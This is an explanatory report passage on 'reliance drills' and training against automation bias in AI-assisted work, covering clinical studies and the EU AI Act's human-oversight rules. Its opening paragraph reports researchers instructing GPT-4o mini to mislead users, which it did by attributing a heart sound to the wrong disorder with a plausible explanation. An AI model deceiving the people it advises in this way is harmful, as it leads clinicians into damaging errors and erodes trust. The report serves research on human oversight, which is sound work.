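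Drills in which an AI deliberately misleads the user would be easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user, and it attributed a heart sound to the wrong disorder with a plausible explanation. Running the drills safely would be harder, because someone has to stop the user before the mistake does damage. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers avoid running drills during medical emergencies, and that organisations use a separate training environment for work in which an error could be catastrophic, such as nuclear command.

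They also recognise that drills could make staff anxious or lead them to rely on the aid too little, and recommend a debriefing after each one. The debriefing matters because frequent drills make the aid look less reliable than it is. If an aid fails once in 100 cases and its users face one drill in every 100, they see twice as many failures as the aid makes. They can correct for this only if they learn which failures were drills.

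A single drill is also a weak test of a person. Someone who misses one mistake in five will pass it 80% of the time, and it would take 11 drills for a 90% chance that they fail at least one. Hunter and colleagues' paper is a proposal, so it cannot show whether drills reduce errors or how many correct recommendations people reject after them.

### Clinical training

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, ten of 57 studies reported over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect AI recommendations. Other studies found that clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even when the AI was performing as well as they should have expected. Trainers have to balance these problems, because including failures in a clinical course could reduce over-reliance but worsen the loss of trust.

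*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review also from 2026, recommends such courses, with simulations in which the AI gives deliberately wrong recommendations. It also suggests that clinicians assess the patient before looking at the AI's advice, and pause when that advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. To support this, the review cites a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations did not fully correct the effect. The study shows why clinicians need some protection, but it did not test whether practice with wrong advice protects them.

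No medical trial seems to have compared practising with an AI that makes mistakes to practising with an error-free one. The workshop on lung scans compared practice with an AI to practice without one. A useful trial would vary only the AI's mistakes in training. Its test would also need to include many correct recommendations, because if it measured only errors prevented, even clinicians who were too suspicious of the AI would appear to do well.

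### Rules and official advice

The EU AI Act addresses automation bias in high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires companies to provide these systems in a way that helps overseers remember that they may rely too readily on the output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations and override its decisions. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

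These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

Article 14 of the Act does not mention practice with failures. A company might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a written warning, because the wording concerns awareness rather than how well people catch mistakes. In the AutoCAMS experiments, all participants had heard a warning, but some still followed wrong diagnoses. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, which gives employers a reason to do more than issue a warning.

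Spain's AI supervisory agency comes closer to recommending practice with failures. Its non-binding guide to human oversight lists "Awareness. Forced error" among the measures for meeting Article 14 (AESIA, 2025).

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), a scientific assessment with input from more than 100 experts, states that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour, and that helping users form accurate expectations may reduce automation bias. It mentions reliance drills, which other researchers have suggested, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not call for failures in training.
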